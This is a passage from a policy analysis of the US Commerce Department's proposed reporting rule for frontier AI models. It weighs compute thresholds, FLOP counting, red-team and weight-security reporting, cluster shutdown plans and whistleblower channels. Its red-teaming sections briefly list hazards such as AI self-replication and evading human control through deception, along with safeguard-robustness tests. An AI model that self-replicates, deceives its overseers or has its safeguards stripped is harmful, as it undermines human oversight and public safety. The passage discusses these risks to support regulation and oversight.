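The order defines a large computing cluster as a set of machines in a single datacenter, connected by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. BIS kept the 10^20 figure but raised the networking speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the single-datacenter requirement. The machines need only be "transitively connected", meaning that two machines count as connected if a chain of fast links joins them.

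Dropping the location requirement brings in clusters that a company has spread over several sites, while the higher speed requirement excludes some clusters with older networks. BIS did not explain either change or say whether the 300 gigabits refer to each link or to all of a machine's links together. A server with eight 200-gigabit links would fall short on the first reading but easily qualify on the second.

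FLI wanted to keep the order's older definition, at least for the chip registry it proposed. Chaudhry quoted that definition in full but gave no reason for preferring it. If BIS had used the order's definition for a registry and its own for notifications, a cluster in one building with slower links could have appeared in the registry without its owner having to notify BIS. The owner of a cluster split between two sites could have had to notify BIS even though the cluster was not in the registry. These differences would have made it harder to check the registry against the notifications.

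The speed of the chips is a bigger uncertainty. Chips calculate faster when they store numbers with fewer binary digits (bits). Nvidia's specifications for the server version of its H100, a widely used AI chip when BIS wrote the proposal, list about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. Both figures exclude sparsity, a technique that doubles the advertised speed by skipping some multiplications by zero. Dividing 10^20 by each speed gives the number of chips in a cluster at the threshold.

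| Speed used in the calculation | Operations per second per H100 | Chips needed to reach 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 9.89 x 10^14 | About 101,100 |
| 8-bit, without sparsity | 1.979 x 10^15 | About 50,500 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity (which BIS ruled out) | 3.958 x 10^15 | About 25,300 |

The owner of 70,000 H100s would therefore have a reportable cluster if performance is measured at 8-bit precision, but not at 16-bit. The phrase "theoretical maximum" supports the 8-bit figure, because developers can train models at that precision. But an owner whose customers all trained at 16 bits could point to the words "for AI training" and argue for the 16-bit figure.

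This ambiguity may grow with newer hardware. In a comment under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, Vladimir_Nesov wrote that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times faster at 8-bit precision than at 16-bit, compared with the usual factor of two. BIS could have avoided the problem by specifying a precision.

The cluster threshold fits the model threshold fairly well, since a cluster at the threshold would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days if it ran at 40 percent of its theoretical maximum speed. Chips fall short of that maximum because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, recommend assuming 30 percent for large language models, which gives about 39 days.

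Smaller clusters can do the same work by running longer. A cluster with a fifth of the threshold performance would need about 145 days at 40 percent utilization. Its owner would not have to report the cluster, but a US company that used it for the run would have to report the run. If the user were a foreign company, the proposed rule might not require either the owner or the user to report anything. Section 4.2(c) of Biden's order addressed that case by requiring Commerce to propose a separate regulation under which US cloud providers would report foreign customers' large training runs.

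### Counting the operations in a training run

A developer can count the operations directly or estimate them from the time its chips spent on the run. For the direct count, a language model performs about two operations per parameter (one of its learned numbers) for each token, or piece of a word, that it processes. Learning from the token also requires working backwards through the network, which takes about twice as many operations, according to Sevilla and colleagues. The total is about six operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens would thus take 6 x (5 x 10^11) x (3.3 x 10^13), or 9.9 x 10^25 operations, just below the threshold.

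The estimate from chip time depends heavily on the assumed utilization. If a developer ran 20,000 H100s for 90 days, the chips could perform at most about 1.5 x 10^26 16-bit operations. At 40 percent utilization the total would be 6.2 x 10^25, and at 30 percent 4.6 x 10^25. The developer would have to report the run if it based the estimate on the chips' maximum speed, but not if it assumed a realistic speed.

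Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* points out that some measuring tools count a multiply-accumulate as one operation, although chip specifications usually count it as two. BIS's note removed that discrepancy, but the draft regulation contained no other rules for counting.

CCIA and SIIA both asked BIS to provide guidance on measuring computing power, for consistency. SIIA argued that a threshold based on computing power would work only if developers measured and reported it in roughly the same way. Both associations recommended the principles of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers. According to SIIA, its member companies had agreed on these principles after BIS sent out the January 2024 survey.

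The request for consistency was reasonable. If a number alone decides who must report, two companies that do the same work should not face different requirements because they calculate that number differently. But the associations were recommending a method written by some of the companies that would have had to report, and not all of its principles would have suited BIS.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* recommends counting every operation equally, whatever its precision. This makes totals easier to compare, but cluster owners would still not know which speed rating to use. The Forum also accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent, which would matter only for runs very close to the threshold.

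The Forum's treatment of recomputation would make more difference. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. The Forum doesn't count these repeated operations because they don't make the model more capable. A backward pass takes twice as many operations as a forward pass, so full recomputation, which adds a second forward pass, increases the total by about a third. A run that needs 8 x 10^25 operations without recomputation would need about 1.07 x 10^26 with it. Read literally, the draft regulation would cover that run, but the Forum's method would exclude it. The Forum has the better argument, since BIS had no reason to treat a developer differently for being short of memory.

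The Forum also excludes versions of a model that the developer discards. This exclusion makes sense for describing a finished model, but BIS wanted notice of runs up to six months in advance, when a developer cannot know which versions it will discard. A run of 2 x 10^26 operations that produced a useless model would also be relevant to BIS's assessment of what US companies could build.

If several variants of a model exceed a threshold, the Forum recommends that the developer report only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months. The developer can use its own overall evaluation to decide which is best. This is a limit on reporting rather than a method of counting, and it might have hidden information that BIS wanted. For example, a variant fine-tuned for biology could go unreported because it was worse than the others at most tasks, even if it was the most dangerous. SIIA asked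 BIS to "mirror" the principles, which would have included this limit. CCIA asked only that BIS draw on them, which would have let BIS adopt just the useful parts.

### Computing power or performance

Better counting would not have satisfied the Center for Data Innovation, which wanted BIS to abandon the compute threshold. Its argument has four premises:

1. The reporting rule should identify the most advanced models and those that could threaten national security.
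2. Computing power is a poor guide to these. Some models that use a lot of it may pose minimal threats, while others that use less but perform better could pose far greater ones.
3. Thresholds based on performance would be more accurate, provided that they changed as AI capabilities and risks changed.
4. The AI Safety Institute, another part of the Commerce Department, had already recommended in draft guidelines that developers assess risk by evaluating capabilities, so a performance threshold would make the department more consistent.

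Later evidence supports the premise about computing power. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI probably used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 performs better on a range of benchmarks. A threshold between the two totals would have triggered a report only for GPT-4.5, the weaker model. In *three issues undermining compute based ai policies*, Epoch AI explains that reinforcement learning and other training after the main run can improve a model a great deal with relatively little computing power, so total computing power is becoming a less reliable indicator of what a model can do.

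The consistency argument is weaker. The Institute's guidelines were meant to help developers assess the risks of their own models, so they did not have to determine which companies should report to the government. The Center itself conceded that the relationship between a model's capability and its risk can be unclear.

The main difficulty with a performance threshold is that a developer can measure a model's performance only after at least some of the training. The order required information about planned activities, including the security of the training process, and a trigger based only on test results would usually have come too late to obtain it. A developer usually does know in advance roughly how many operations a large run will use, because it has to reserve the chips.

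Developers can make forecasts, though. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that researchers can use pretraining loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. But it does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, among other things. It also gives little direct evidence of whether a model could help someone make a weapon. BIS could have asked developers for such forecasts, but making a legal duty depend on them would have been difficult.

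A performance threshold would also need a test. SIIA warned that the benchmarks in BIS's survey were imperfect, open to gaming and likely to change. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks stop being useful within years or even months because models reach the top scores. The paper combines 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, on which GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. A regulator could set a threshold on such a scale and keep it as individual benchmarks stopped being useful. But the scale measures general ability, and a model unusually good at one dangerous task could still score below the threshold.

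The Center also wanted to protect open-source developers, but its proposed performance threshold could have made compliance harder for them. A small group would have to test its model to find out whether the rule applied, while under a compute threshold it would know without testing that the rule did not.

The safety groups knew that computing power was an imperfect measure. MIRI listed several ways a model can become more capable without much additional training: fine-tuning, better prompts, access to outside tools, and more computing power when it answers questions. Its example of the last was OpenAI's o1, released a month before the comment deadline. MIRI still considered pre-training compute the best measure available and wanted BIS to keep using it until a better one appeared. The Center for AI Policy supported it as an "interim and evolving threshold". Encode Justice thought it was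 probably the best proxy for risk at the time but wanted BIS to modify or replace it as soon as possible.

The Frontier Model Forum similarly preferred thresholds based on capabilities in the long run, and suggested that computing power could be one of several triggers for examining a model more closely. BIS could have combined the two approaches by using computing power to identify planned training runs and also requiring developers to report any model, whatever its size, that they found to have a specified dangerous capability. A small developer would then have had to report any dangerous result it found, but not to run tests just to find out whether the rule applied.

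### How quickly the threshold ages

MIRI wrote that the computing power required to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months because developers were finding better training methods. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take an eighth as many, or 1.25 x 10^25, in two years, so a threshold set today would become outdated.

Newer estimates mostly suggest faster progress. Ho and colleagues used their capability scale to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing power. They first compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Models in the same generation shared methods and data, so the differences between them showed how much additional computing power raised capability. They then calculated how much the leading models had improved beyond what their computing power would explain. Their central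 estimate is that the computing power needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

That estimate is very uncertain. The annual reduction could be anything from zero to fiftyfold, depending on which Llama generation Ho and colleagues used. They also did not have enough data to test whether progress is equally fast for small and large training runs, so they assumed it is. That assumption matters for a threshold at 10^26 because much of the evidence comes from smaller models.

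*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold a year using a different method, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. This estimate includes improvements made after pre-training, but it relies on only two model families to measure the effect of computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold from a 2024 study.

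| Source | Annual reduction | Halving time | Operations needed after two years for a result that once took 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | About 2.8-fold | 8 months | 1.25 x 10^25 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 4.6 to 12 months | 2.8 x 10^24 to 2.5 x 10^25 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | About 3.5-fold | 6.6 months | 8.2 x 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues (central estimate) | About 6-fold | 4.6 months | 2.8 x 10^24 |

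Everyone who commented on revising the thresholds supported it, and the order already required regular updates. Encode wanted revisions twice a year. But the commenters and BIS seem to have expected the thresholds to move in different directions. MIRI discussed only lowering them. BIS wrote that updates might limit the number of additional companies that had to report, which suggests raising them.

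Raising or lowering the threshold could be justified, depending on its purpose. If BIS wanted to track models that could help a novice make a weapon, it would have to lower the threshold as such models took less computing power to train. If it wanted to track only the largest projects, it would have to raise the threshold, because the computing power used for these has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. BIS had both aims, and agreeing to revise the threshold regularly would not have settled which should come first.

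In December 2026, Anthropic's Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. The total included reinforcement learning and other later training, according to backslashN, who cited a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. Most of these models would not have triggered a notification on their own under the proposed rule.

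Anthropic might still have been subject to the rule, since "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir_Nesov guessed in the LessWrong discussion that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, were above the reporting threshold. If they were, or if Anthropic had a cluster above the threshold for clusters, BIS could have asked about its smaller models too. But a company with equally efficient methods and no model or cluster above the thresholds could have built a frontier model without notifying BIS.

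McCandlish's conclusion from the figures is close to the Center for Data Innovation's argument. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an account by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models, and that regulators should also consider what models can do. Anthropic had described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June 2026 it had proposed 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower number to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the proposal more credible. The claim is also flattering to Anthropic, because it implies that the competitors are less efficient.

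There is no reliable public count of the models above 10^26 operations. Developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders have to estimate it. McCandlish said that outside estimates for Claude were generally too high. MIRI had hoped that BIS would use the companies' reports to revise its thresholds. The reports would have given BIS a better count of the largest models, but it would have learned about capable smaller models only from companies that already had to report for another reason.

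### Models trained on biological sequences

The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences. BIS left these models to a separate survey. Because the draft regulation covered any AI model above 10^26 operations, it would still have applied to biological models above that threshold, but not to those between 10^23 and 10^26.

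A survey is weaker than a standing duty to report because BIS has to know whom to ask. BIS may still have chosen a survey because a standing duty with a threshold of 10^23 operations could have reached far more organizations than the 15 or fewer it expected. At 40 percent utilization and 16-bit precision, 100 H100s could perform that many operations in about 29 days, which some university laboratories could afford.

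Encode Justice supported the lower threshold but objected to the word "primarily". If it means more than half of the training data, a developer could avoid the threshold by adding non-biological data. Encode compared a model whose data is 60 percent biological with one whose data is 40 percent biological but twice as large in total. The second model has learned from a third more biological data, but only the first would count as trained primarily on biological data.

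Encode suggested either a fixed percentage or a fixed quantity of biological data, and admitted that both were imperfect. A percentage would make the word precise, but it would solve the problem in Encode's example only if BIS set it at 40 percent or lower. A fixed quantity would solve it, but the right number would change as developers learned to do more with less data.

Another option would be to count only the operations that a model spends on biological data. Adding other data would then not affect whether the model crossed the threshold. But a general model trained with 10^25 operations would cross it if just 1 percent of them were spent on biological data, so BIS would have had to decide whether to require reports on such models.

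Each of these definitions would have missed some of the specialized models that worried Encode. The group cited a 2022 news story about an AI system that suggested 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours. That system designed small molecules, which are not biological sequences, so a developer could build a similar one using well under 10^26 operations and meet neither threshold.

### Thresholds in California, New York and the European Union

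Later US laws kept the order's threshold for general models, while the European Union set one ten times lower. *estimating llm training flops on the nvidia jetson orin nano*, a post about checking developers' figures, gives the California and EU thresholds.

| Rule | Threshold in operations | Main difference from the BIS proposal |
|---|---|---|
| BIS proposal (2024) | More than 10^26 in a training run | |
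| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Adds up the original training and later modifications |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 | Has additional duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Treats the number as a presumption that the developer can challenge |

California's SB 53 avoids the ambiguity about separate runs by counting the computing power for the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The developer in the earlier example, with 8 x 10^25 operations of pre-training and 4 x 10^25 of reinforcement learning, would clearly be above the threshold. California also has a state department review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, which take effect only if the legislature adopts them. This process is slower than the twice-yearly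 revisions Encode wanted from BIS.

The EU comes closest to combining the two approaches that commenters debated. It uses computing power as an early, simple test and lets evidence of performance correct the result in either direction. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have capabilities that create "systemic risk", meaning risk that could affect the whole EU market or society. The developer can present evidence that its model lacks these capabilities. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users.

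The EU also counts computing power differently from the Frontier Model Forum. The recitals to the AI Act, which explain its provisions, include the computing power used to generate synthetic training data, but the Forum's principles do not mention it. A developer that used a large model to write the training data for a smaller one might therefore report a much higher total to the EU than it would have reported to the US government under the Forum's method.

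At MIRI's rate of progress, a threshold of 10^26 in October 2024 would have been equivalent to about 1.25 x 10^25 two years later, close to the EU's threshold and the one Anthropic proposed. At Ho and colleagues' central rate, even 10^25 would have been too high by then. Both comparisons assume that 10^26 was the right threshold in 2024, which neither BIS nor the commenters showed.

Lowering the threshold, as MIRI advised, would also have made SIIA's concern about start-ups more plausible than it was at 10^26 operations. At 40 percent utilization and an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each H100, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, but a run of 10^25 would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. BIS could have reduced this problem by reserving some duties for developers with high revenue, as California and New York do.

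Under all these rules, developers count their own training operations, and regulators depend on the totals they report. *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano* points out that regulators have no technical means of verifying those totals.

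## What a report should contain and how it could be checked

BIS would have learned little more from a notification than that a company planned a large training run or cluster. It meant to learn the rest from its questionnaire, but the draft regulation gave only four broad topics for the questions. The safety groups wanted to add topics, and the trade associations wanted to limit them. BIS planned to take the companies' answers largely on trust, but some of the safety groups suggested ways to check them.

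### Red-team results

Under the draft in the Federal Register, BIS would ask companies for the results of "relevant" red-team testing and for the measures they had taken to meet safety objectives. The draft does not define which tests are relevant. Its definition of red-teaming also covers tests for discriminatory outputs and general limitations, so a company could have answered at length without mentioning weapons.

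METR rewrote this topic to name four hazards. A company that had tested for any of them would have to report the results:

- making it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them;
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- self-replication or propagation.

The list comes from Executive Order 14110. BIS repeated it in the preamble but left it out of the regulation, the part companies would have had to obey. In the order, the list applied only until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed guidance on red-team testing. BIS may have dropped the list because that guidance was coming, but it also dropped the order's reference to the guidance.

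METR's list also has gaps. It mentions only biological weapons, whereas the draft's definition of a dual-use foundation model also mentions chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. The definition also includes evading human control through deception, which METR covered in its suggested tests but not in its redraft. BIS could have filled these gaps by combining the two lists.

METR also wanted to restore the link to NIST by referring to NIST AI 800-1, the AI Safety Institute's draft guidance on preventing the misuse of dual-use foundation models. This would have helped define "relevant". But under METR's wording, companies would have reported results "based on" the guidance, so a company might have argued that it could leave out tests that used other methods, at least for hazards not on the list.

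The guidance was also unfinished and disputed. BSA, a trade association for software companies, objected that giving third parties open-ended access to models could create new vulnerabilities and put proprietary technology at risk. BIS would have faced such disputes over its own rule if it had tied the rule to the guidance.

METR's last correction replaces "performance" with "safety" in a phrase that BIS copied from the order. The draft gives "mitigations to improve performance on these red-team tests" as an example of a safety measure, but many red-team tests measure how well a model does something dangerous. If a model's score on a test of biological weapons knowledge rises from 40 to 70 percent, its performance has improved and it has become more dangerous.

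The phrase was ambiguous, but no company would have taken it as an instruction to make a model better at giving advice on weapons. The ambiguity would have mattered more when BIS compared scores, because a high score is a good result on some of the tests METR suggested and a bad result on others.

| Domain | One of METR's suggested measures | What a higher result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological hazards | More dangerous knowledge |
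| Cyberattacks | Share of tasks solved on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level security challenges | Greater ability to attack |
| AI research | Score on MLE-bench, a set of machine learning engineering tasks | Greater ability to speed up AI development |
| Robustness | Success rate of attacks on the model's safeguards in HarmBench | Weaker safeguards |
| Deception | Robustness of methods for detecting deceptive models | Better oversight |

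METR wanted developers to report the methods behind some results. For a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help, BIS would need to know how experienced the participants were, how much time they had and whether the developer had trained the model to refuse harmful requests. If a model that refuses such requests gives no uplift, this may show only that its safeguards worked, and someone who stole the model might be able to remove them.

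The redraft covers only tests that a company has conducted, so a company that never tested for biological risks would have nothing to report about them. BIS could have asked each company to state whether it had tested for each hazard and, if not, why. This would have shown BIS which tests were missing without requiring companies to run them.

### Raw data or essential data points

Chaudhry, writing for FLI, wanted much more detail about each test, including the raw inputs and outputs, the errors found and any outliers the company had excluded. Companies usually report average results, which can hide the most dangerous ones. In Chaudhry's example, 100 biology experts test a model and find that it makes them 10 percent better on average at obtaining a biological weapon. Ten of them may have found a way to gain 20 percent, while another ten gained nothing.

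For a risk like this, the best results matter more than the average, since a single successful attacker could cause a catastrophe. But some testers will do better than others by chance, and raw data would help BIS tell when that had happened. If the ten most successful experts had all used the same kind of prompt, for example, BIS would have good reason to think that their success wasn't just luck.

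The trade associations wanted BIS to collect less. SIIA asked for strict data minimization, with companies handing over only records narrowly tailored to national defense. CCIA's *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024) asked for predictable surveys limited to "essential data points", with some flexibility as benchmarks and threats changed. Neither association said which data points it considered essential, so the principle is little help in deciding whether BIS should ask for outliers.

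Security is a better argument for data minimization than the burden on companies. When a test finds that a model can help someone make a weapon, the raw output may include usable instructions. If every developer sent such material to BIS, the agency would hold the most dangerous answers from the leading models, and its security would matter even more.

Chaudhry suggested that companies that could not share their data report the range and distribution of the results instead. BIS could have made this the normal requirement and told companies to keep the raw data in case it asked for them. The DPA, as BIS quoted it in the Federal Register, lets the government require companies to keep records as well as submit reports. California later adopted a similar idea in SB 53, which requires developers that redact their published safety documents to keep the redacted information for five years, according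 to the text of the law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

FLI also wanted BIS to receive anonymized profiles of the testers, listing their field, years of experience, certifications, type of employer and conflicts of interest. A test that finds no problems is much weaker evidence of safety if the testers knew little about the subject or would profit from the model's release. But few people are experts in both biological weapons and AI testing, so a profile this detailed might identify a tester even without a name.

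*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) proposes a less intrusive approach to the same problem, in which developers disclose which internal groups and outside bodies will test a model, what resources they have and how many weeks they will get. This would have exposed the kind of hurried testing that Encode Justice complained about, though it would not show whether the testers were competent.

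SIIA wanted companies to be able to explain their answers in their own words. One of its three reasons was that developers often apply safeguards in the application as well as in the model. If a company filters dangerous requests in its chatbot, for example, a test of the model alone would make the product look less safe than it is. That is a fair point about the product. But BIS also wanted to know what a thief could do with the model, and a thief would not have to use the chatbot's filters, so BIS needed results both with and without the safeguards.

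SIIA's second reason for preferring questions about safeguards to the survey's question about pausing was that companies' safety frameworks, their policies for managing severe risks, were still evolving. MIRI wanted BIS to ask who could shut down a dangerous project and by what criteria. A company can answer both kinds of question by describing its safeguards and saying what it would do if they failed.

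The remaining reason was the limited role of outside evaluators. BIS could have allowed for this by asking what the evaluators did, without assuming that they had approved anything. California's law takes this approach by requiring large developers to publish a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

Free-form answers would have been harder to compare, and SIIA itself wanted companies to measure computing power consistently. BIS could have asked for standard figures and let companies explain them.

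### Forecasts and plain-language summaries

In addition to test results, which describe existing models, Palisade Research wanted companies to estimate when they or others would develop models with particular dangerous capabilities, such as helping non-experts make weapons. MIRI asked for companies' internal forecasts, and METR suggested asking employees how much they expected AI progress to speed up over the next year.

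A forecast could be more useful to BIS than a test result, because BIS wanted to prepare the defense industry for hostile uses of AI. It would also take little extra work if the company had already made one for its own planning. But in a forecast written for the government, a company hoping for public investment could exaggerate how soon a capability would arrive, and one worried about regulation could do the opposite. MIRI requested existing internal forecasts, which would be less open to this problem than new estimates written for BIS. BIS could have compared either kind of forecast with what later happened and given more weight to the companies that had been right.

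Palisade also proposed adding a short summary form for readers without technical training, highlighting the information most important for defense. This would have partly addressed SIIA's worry that BIS would receive more data than it could handle. But busy officials might have read only the summary, and the company would have chosen what to emphasize in it. Fixed questions, such as what the most dangerous result was in each area, would have limited that choice.

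MIRI wanted BIS to ask companies about their research too, including new training methods, unpublished efficiency gains and the use of AI to speed up their own work. The answers would have helped BIS keep its thresholds up to date. They would also have included some of the companies' most valuable secrets, and MIRI itself compared the most sensitive of these to weapons designs. BIS could have asked how much a new method reduced the computing power needed without asking how it worked.

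### Model weights

Under the proposed rule, BIS would ask companies who owned and possessed the weights of dual-use foundation models, and how the weights were protected. METR and MIRI both suggested that companies describe these protections using the five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report. METR wanted a checklist showing which measures from each level a company had and had not adopted. This would make companies easy to compare, but the list of missing protections would also be useful to anyone trying to steal the weights.

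MIRI wanted BIS to go further and ask about background checks, employees who had recently left, recent security incidents, and how companies separated sensitive information between teams. The questions about former employees are the hardest to justify. An outline of the company's departure procedure would show whether it withdrew access promptly, without giving the government records on each person who left.

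The Center for Data Innovation objected to the requirement to report "ownership and possession" because it thought open-source contributors, who may work informally and in different countries, were poorly equipped to track who owned a model and how it was secured. The Center asked BIS to adjust the requirements but did not suggest how.

The objection is weak for the most likely case, in which a single company trains a model and then releases its weights for anyone to download. The company knows who trained the model and the terms of its release. It can report that the weights are public, even though it doesn't know who has copies. Its security measures matter for those weights only until their release. SB 53 accounts for this by requiring large developers to describe how they secure "unreleased" weights.

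People who merely downloaded the weights would not have had to report, because downloading a model is not an applicable activity. But if a cloud company had to answer BIS's questions because of its cluster, the words "any dual-use foundation models" could have covered copies that its customers stored there. BIS could have avoided this by excluding weights that were already public.

The Center's objection fits a dispersed volunteer project much better. The model might have no owner, and thousands of people might hold copies during training without being able to promise that the others would keep theirs secure. But such a project would have great difficulty reaching the threshold. At 40 percent utilization and 16-bit precision, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 8,000 H100 chips running for a year. Volunteers using home graphics cards a tenth as fast would need about 80,000 of them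 running day and night for the same period. Even this estimate is optimistic, because home internet connections are much slower than the links inside a datacenter.

Volunteers could reach the threshold with a donated cluster, and BIS could then have questioned whoever supplied it. Volunteers who only fine-tuned a company's released model would have been far below the threshold, since the draft counted the operations in a training run. The Center's concern would have been more realistic for biological models because their threshold was much lower, but BIS could have worded the ownership question differently in its separate survey of those models.

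### Computing clusters

None of the draft's four topics mentions clusters, so MIRI proposed a fifth, on their location, capabilities, usage and security. Its list of possible questions went well beyond the location and total computing power that the order required:

- **Hardware:** the types and numbers of chips, the connections between them, planned expansions, and recent sales or disposals, including who received the equipment.
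- **Power:** total electricity use, planned upgrades and long-term agreements with suppliers.
- **Customers:** the identity of those buying large amounts of computing power, and how much of the cluster they used for training, for running finished models and for other work.
- **Security:** certifications, physical access and the monitoring of users.
- **Emergencies:** how to shut the cluster down, and who could order it.

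The hardware questions are the easiest to defend. Computing power depends on the number and type of chips, so an owner must already know most of the answers to work out whether it has to report. Electricity use would help check the reported number of chips. At Nvidia's rated maximum of 700 watts per chip, the 50,500 H100s needed to reach the threshold at 8-bit precision would draw about 35 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. An owner that reported half as many chips would have trouble explaining why it used so much electricity.

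The questions about customers would have been much more intrusive. MIRI wanted information even on customers below the reporting threshold, because someone might split a large run across several smaller purchases to avoid reporting it. It acknowledged that cloud companies would have to know what their customers used the machines for. Many customers would object, and the great majority would have nothing to do with dual-use foundation models. Data minimization makes the most sense here, and BIS could have limited the question to customers whose combined purchases would be enough for a reportable run.

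MIRI supported the emergency questions with the example of a datacenter fire in France, where cutting the electricity took three hours because there was no universal switch. A shutdown plan would be useful in a fire or a cyberattack. MIRI also wanted clusters to have one so that someone could stop dangerous AI development, a much more controversial purpose. BIS could have asked about the plan without taking a position on when anyone should use it.

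### Relying on what companies report

Asking more detailed questions would not have shown BIS whether the answers were true. The draft rule let BIS return incomplete answers and ask about unclear ones, but it described no procedure for checking them. In Mondaq's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future*, a law firm found it unclear whether the rule would have "significant bite".

Knowingly lying to a federal agency about something important is a crime, so a company would have had good reason to avoid plain falsehoods. In explaining its authority, BIS noted that the DPA authorizes inspections of property and records and the taking of sworn testimony, but it did not say when it might use these powers to check a report.

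Companies would have been more likely to answer selectively than to lie. A company could truthfully report its average test score but leave out a disturbing outlier. California's SB 53 prohibits materially "false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. That covers some misleading omissions, but the state must still discover them.

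### Reports from employees

Employees may know when their company's report is wrong. IAPS, FLI and Palisade Research all wanted BIS to accept information directly from employees, and IAPS wanted third parties to be able to use the same channel.

Chaudhry gave several reasons. Employees may fear reprisals if they raise a concern internally, and a company might mislead BIS on purpose. Researchers can also reasonably disagree about what a test shows, and the company may prefer the interpretation that suits its strategy. The last reason is the most persuasive because it does not assume wrongdoing. Even if a company answered every question honestly, BIS would still hear only one side of an internal disagreement.

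Palisade made the most detailed proposal, for a channel through which employees could report inaccurate filings and other risks to safety or national security, ideally anonymously and with legal protection from retaliation. Companies would have to tell their staff about the channel and affirm that confidentiality agreements did not prevent anyone from using it. Palisade thought anonymity would be valuable even if BIS could not provide legal protection.

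Anonymity is hard to guarantee when only a few people know a secret. Palisade suggested that employees write to the same email address companies would use for their notifications, but ordinary email does little to protect a sender's identity. BIS would have needed a separate system and staff who could tell a serious warning from a misunderstanding or a grudge.

Whistleblowers' need for protection is well supported. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined a random sample of well-known whistleblowers from several industries. Organizations retaliated in 57 to 67 percent of the cases, and fear of retaliation was a deterrent in over 40 percent. Only 13 percent of the whistleblowers reported anonymously, but that figure probably understates how much people value anonymity, because anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become well known.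 The sample also includes only people whose reports succeeded, so it cannot measure how many others stayed silent.

The study gives less support to Chaudhry's hope that employees would provide an early warning. Half of the whistleblowers first went to someone inside their organization. At least two thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the problem, but a year is a long time in AI development. Although some may have acted within days, BIS could not have relied on employees for urgent warnings.

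Beri and Baker recommend paying whistleblowers a share of the resulting penalty, similar to the 10 to 30 percent that US financial regulators offer. This would have achieved little at BIS, where the maximum fine was $10,000. An employee who risked a career at a leading AI company would have received $1,000 to $3,000 of that.

California has since given some AI employees the legal protection that Palisade wanted, through SB 53. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the legislature cited in the bill, noted that whistleblower protections are generally weaker in the private sector, which builds most of the large models. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not prevent certain employees from disclosing a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, or retaliate against them for doing so. These employees can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager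 or colleague with the power to act.

The law also makes retaliation easier to prove. If an employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation, and inform their officers and directors every quarter. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticized the provisions but welcomed the protection for internal reporting and the duty to tell employees about their rights.

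These protections cover fewer people and less information than the commenters wanted. They apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another role who noticed a dangerous result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. These protections also require the danger to be specific, substantial and catastrophic, with "catastrophic" defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A researcher whose only concern was that the company had interpreted a test too optimistically would probably not qualify.

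SB 53 would nevertheless have worked well with a federal channel. BIS is a federal authority, so a covered employee in California could now take a qualifying concern to it with legal protection, but BIS has no office set up to receive it.

### Interviews with staff

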